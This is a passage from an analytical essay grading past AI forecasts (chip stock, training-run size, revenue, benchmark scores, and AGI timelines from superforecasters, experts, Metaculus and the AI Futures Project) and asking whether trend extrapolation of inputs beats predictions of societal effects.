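|---|---|---|
| New capacity in 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 11 million | About 13 million |
| World stock at the end of 2025 | 18 million | About 20 million |
| Growth of the stock in 2025 | 2.1× | 2.9× |
| Growth of the leading company's computing power | 3.4× a year | About 4× in 2025 |
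| Largest training run by early 2026 (FLOP) | 4 × 10²⁷ | 5 × 10²⁶ (largest known) |

The measured figures come from Epoch AI, except for the leading company's growth, which is a rough calculation based on the 3.2-fold rise in OpenAI's data-centre power in 2025 and the increase of about a third in computing power per watt that Dean's assumptions imply. Dean's forecast looks less accurate on the world stock's growth in 2025 than on its level because he assumed a larger stock at the start of the year.

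If yearly sales keep growing 2.5-fold, the stock will pass 100 million around September 2027, a few months earlier than the end-of-year date he expected. That would be a good result for a forecast made almost three years ahead.

His revenue forecast of $45 billion for the leading company in 2026 was also slightly low. Anthropic earned $33.2 billion in the first nine months, so it will beat his forecast unless its revenue falls by almost a third in the last quarter.

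His least accurate forecast was for the size of the largest training run, which matters more for predicting what AI can do than the total number of chips. The run he projected for early 2026 was eight times as large as the largest known one. Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess was that by early 2026 no leading company had trained a model with substantially more computation than OpenAI used for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. They were very unsure, because companies rarely publish such figures. If they are right, developers had the chips but used them for other work, such as experiments and serving customers.

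### What superforecasters expected in 2022

The best-documented forecasts by people who doubted the trends come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked in teams and explained their forecasts in writing.

The median superforecaster predicted that the computing for the most expensive AI training run by the end of 2024 would cost $35 million (Hadshar, 2023, *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*). Their typical upper estimate, meant to have only a 5% chance of being too low, was about $70 million. At the price of computation they expected, $35 million would buy about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly more than GPT-4 used.

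OpenAI trained GPT-4 in mid-2022, while the tournament was still running. Dean puts the cost at around $100 million, and *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* cites an Epoch estimate of $50 million. By either estimate, OpenAI had already spent more than the forecast for 2024 when the participants submitted their final answers. They could not have known this, because OpenAI did not announce the model until March 2023. Part of their error was therefore about current spending, since forecasters who rely on published models start from a figure that is already out of date.

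The tournament's forecasters also expected spending to grow slowly afterwards. Hadshar infers from their forecasts that spending on the largest run would double every 8.4 years, reaching only about $300 million by 2050. Metaculus has already settled the first year of a similar question, *What will the most expensive AI training run be*, at $178 million. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* finds that the tournament's range for spending growth does not overlap with the range Epoch extrapolated from past trends.

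The participants gave several reasons for expecting low spending:

- training costs had been stable at around $10 million for a few years;
- large technology companies were cutting costs;
- a shortage of text would lead to smaller language models;
- cheaper chips and better algorithms would offset the cost of larger models;
- the recent growth could not continue for many more years.

Some of these reasons were sensible in 2022, and the big technology companies' capital expenditure did fall slightly in 2023 before rising by 56% in 2024. But the last reason has little bearing on 2024, because Google could easily have paid for a run costing hundreds of millions of dollars and so was still far from that limit. The lower forecasts mostly came from multiplying current costs by a modest factor, while the higher ones came from asking what companies could afford.

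Discussion made some forecasts less accurate. The experts initially forecast much higher spending than the superforecasters did, but lowered their forecasts after the teams exchanged arguments.

Forecasters who trusted the trends also made errors. In 2020, Cotra expected a training run costing $1 billion by 2025, though by 2022 she thought this less likely. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* judges her a bit too aggressive and the tournament much too conservative.

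Her largest error was in the other direction. She expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year, but the actual rate was about 200%, according to a passage by Scott Alexander that a reader quotes under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. She had relied mainly on a study of AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012. Alexander explains that researchers had already found most of the easy gains on that task, while newer and harder tasks left more room.

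When Hadshar put the superforecasters' figures for spending, chip prices and algorithms into Cotra's model, the median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2090.

### Test scores and the tournament's overall accuracy

The participants also underestimated how well AI would do on tests. In 2025 the institute checked the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had come due. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to the results that AI actually achieved:

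| Test | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four misses are serious but not independent. The same improvement in language models led to all four results, so a forecaster who failed to predict it once was likely to fail each time.

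Although the superforecasters and the experts both underestimated progress in software, they overestimated it for equipment that had to be built. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts expected $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Superforecasters also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air by a factor of 32, and the experts by a factor of 60.

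Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The typical member of each group did not beat the simple rules of assuming that nothing changes or extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts did much better than the typical individual, but did not clearly beat extending the trend. This is some of the best evidence for forecasting by extending trends, though the institute notes that the simple rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

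Forecasters have kept underestimating how well AI systems would score on tests. The institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, and in 2026 it reported that, based on recent benchmark scores, the median expert appeared to be substantially underestimating progress.

The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on short-range questions and their estimates of the risk of various catastrophes by 2100. The superforecasters' errors about mathematics tests therefore do not show that their low estimates of extinction risk are wrong.

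### How AGI forecasts have moved

Most AGI forecasts have moved earlier since 2022, but hardly any two describe the same event. The 2022 figures for the tournament and Metaculus come from *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023).

| Source | Event | Earlier median | Latest median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI | 2028 (in October 2022) | August 2028 (in July 2026) |
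| Metaculus | First general AI | 2040 (in October 2022) | October 2032 (in July 2026) |
| AI Impacts survey of researchers | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2060 (in 2022) | 2047 (in 2023) |
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | Full automation of coding | About 2027 (when writing *AI 2027*) | 2029 (in February 2026) |
| Superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | Advanced AI, then AGI | 2060 (in 2022) | 2047 (in 2026) |
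| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute | Advanced AI, then AGI | 2046 (in 2022) | 2050 (in 2026) |

Metaculus's date for weakly general AI has hardly changed in almost four years. That is a good sign for the forecast, because an event six years away in 2022 should be about two years away in 2026. The date for the first general AI, which has stricter criteria, has moved almost eight years earlier.

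The institute's two surveys are hard to compare because their targets differ. In 2022, "advanced AI" meant one system that could pass a two-hour Turing test against determined questioners, answer questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and quickly learn an old Atari game. In 2026, AGI meant outperforming a top professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The experts' date was four years later in the second survey, but the target was much harder, so they may well have become more optimistic about AI's progress.

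The 2026 dates are also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, so a conditional median of 2050 implies about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. Reporting 2050 as the experts' median without that condition would overstate their confidence.

The AI Futures Project lengthened its forecasts in 2025, a year in which AI progressed at two-thirds of the expected speed by the project's own grading. Lifland said on AXRP that the timeline in its AI 2027 scenario had been close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. In February 2026, Kokotajlo gave 2029 as his median for full automation of coding, and Lifland gave the early 2030s.

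Researchers' answers also depend heavily on the wording of the question. Between 2022 and 2023, the median date in the AI Impacts survey for machines outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, while the median for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. Such a large shift suggests few researchers had a firm view of when labour would be fully automated.

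80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes the gap between AI's performance on tidy tests and on messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. The best attempts to measure this gap are still odd experiments, such as having AI systems manage a real café and shop, including the staff, suppliers and paperwork.

### Do straight lines predict inputs better than effects?

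The record seems to support extrapolating inputs such as chips and revenue. Dean's projection of the world's chips was close, and revenue has grown faster than most forecasters expected. But the fast growth in training compute that OpenAI found in 2018 did not last, and Dean's figure for the largest training run was much too high.

Forecasters have been wrong in both directions about test scores. The tournament participants' forecasts were far too low in 2022. Respondents to a survey about 2025 expected a best score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, but the actual figure was 81%. They underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by about half. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* finds that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast higher scores. These expectations don't have to go together, because someone can expect rapid progress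 on tests and still think that tests have little to do with human-level AI.

Predictions about effects in the world have done worse. In 2021 Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a five-year forecast that helped make his reputation. Astral Codex Ten considers it remarkably accurate but lists some mistakes. The forecast had the United States restricting chip exports to China in 2024 and AI beating people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in 2022. It also predicted a wave of AI propaganda, which did not arrive. In this small sample, AI's ability came sooner than expected, but its expected effect on society did not appear.

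More ambitious claims have failed too. In 2024 Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the next year. *2025 in AI predictions* scores that prediction as mostly false. Marcus recalls promises made in 2012 that everyone would have driverless cars by 2017. Amodei's prediction about office jobs is not yet due.

However, most of these failures provide little evidence about how reliable trend extrapolation is. Musk did not extend a measured series, and there was no long record of AI propaganda or driverless taxis to extend. The comparison is mostly between extrapolations of inputs and guesses about effects. Where usage has been tracked over time, as with Waymo's rides or ChatGPT's users, it has grown quickly but unevenly.

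The sample is also too small. Suppose eight of ten forecasts of inputs were correct, but only three of ten forecasts of effects were. If both kinds were equally reliable and every forecast were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time. Real forecasts are far from independent, because many come from the same few people and depend on the same models. Twenty of them may contain no more information than five or six independent forecasts.

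Selection makes the problem worse. Many people published forecasts in 2021, and readers remember Kokotajlo's because it turned out well. Critics remember the most embarrassing promises. People also score forecasts of inputs more often, because a number of chips is easier to check than a change in society.

The tournament avoids much of this selection because the institute fixed its questions before anyone knew the answers. But only a few of the 38 settled questions concern AI, and most of those are about test scores. The next batch will be settled in 2030 and includes a question on the share of adults in rich countries who are working or looking for work. Another question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have declared by then that AGI exists. In 2022 the median superforecaster gave that a 1% chance, and the median AI expert 9%.
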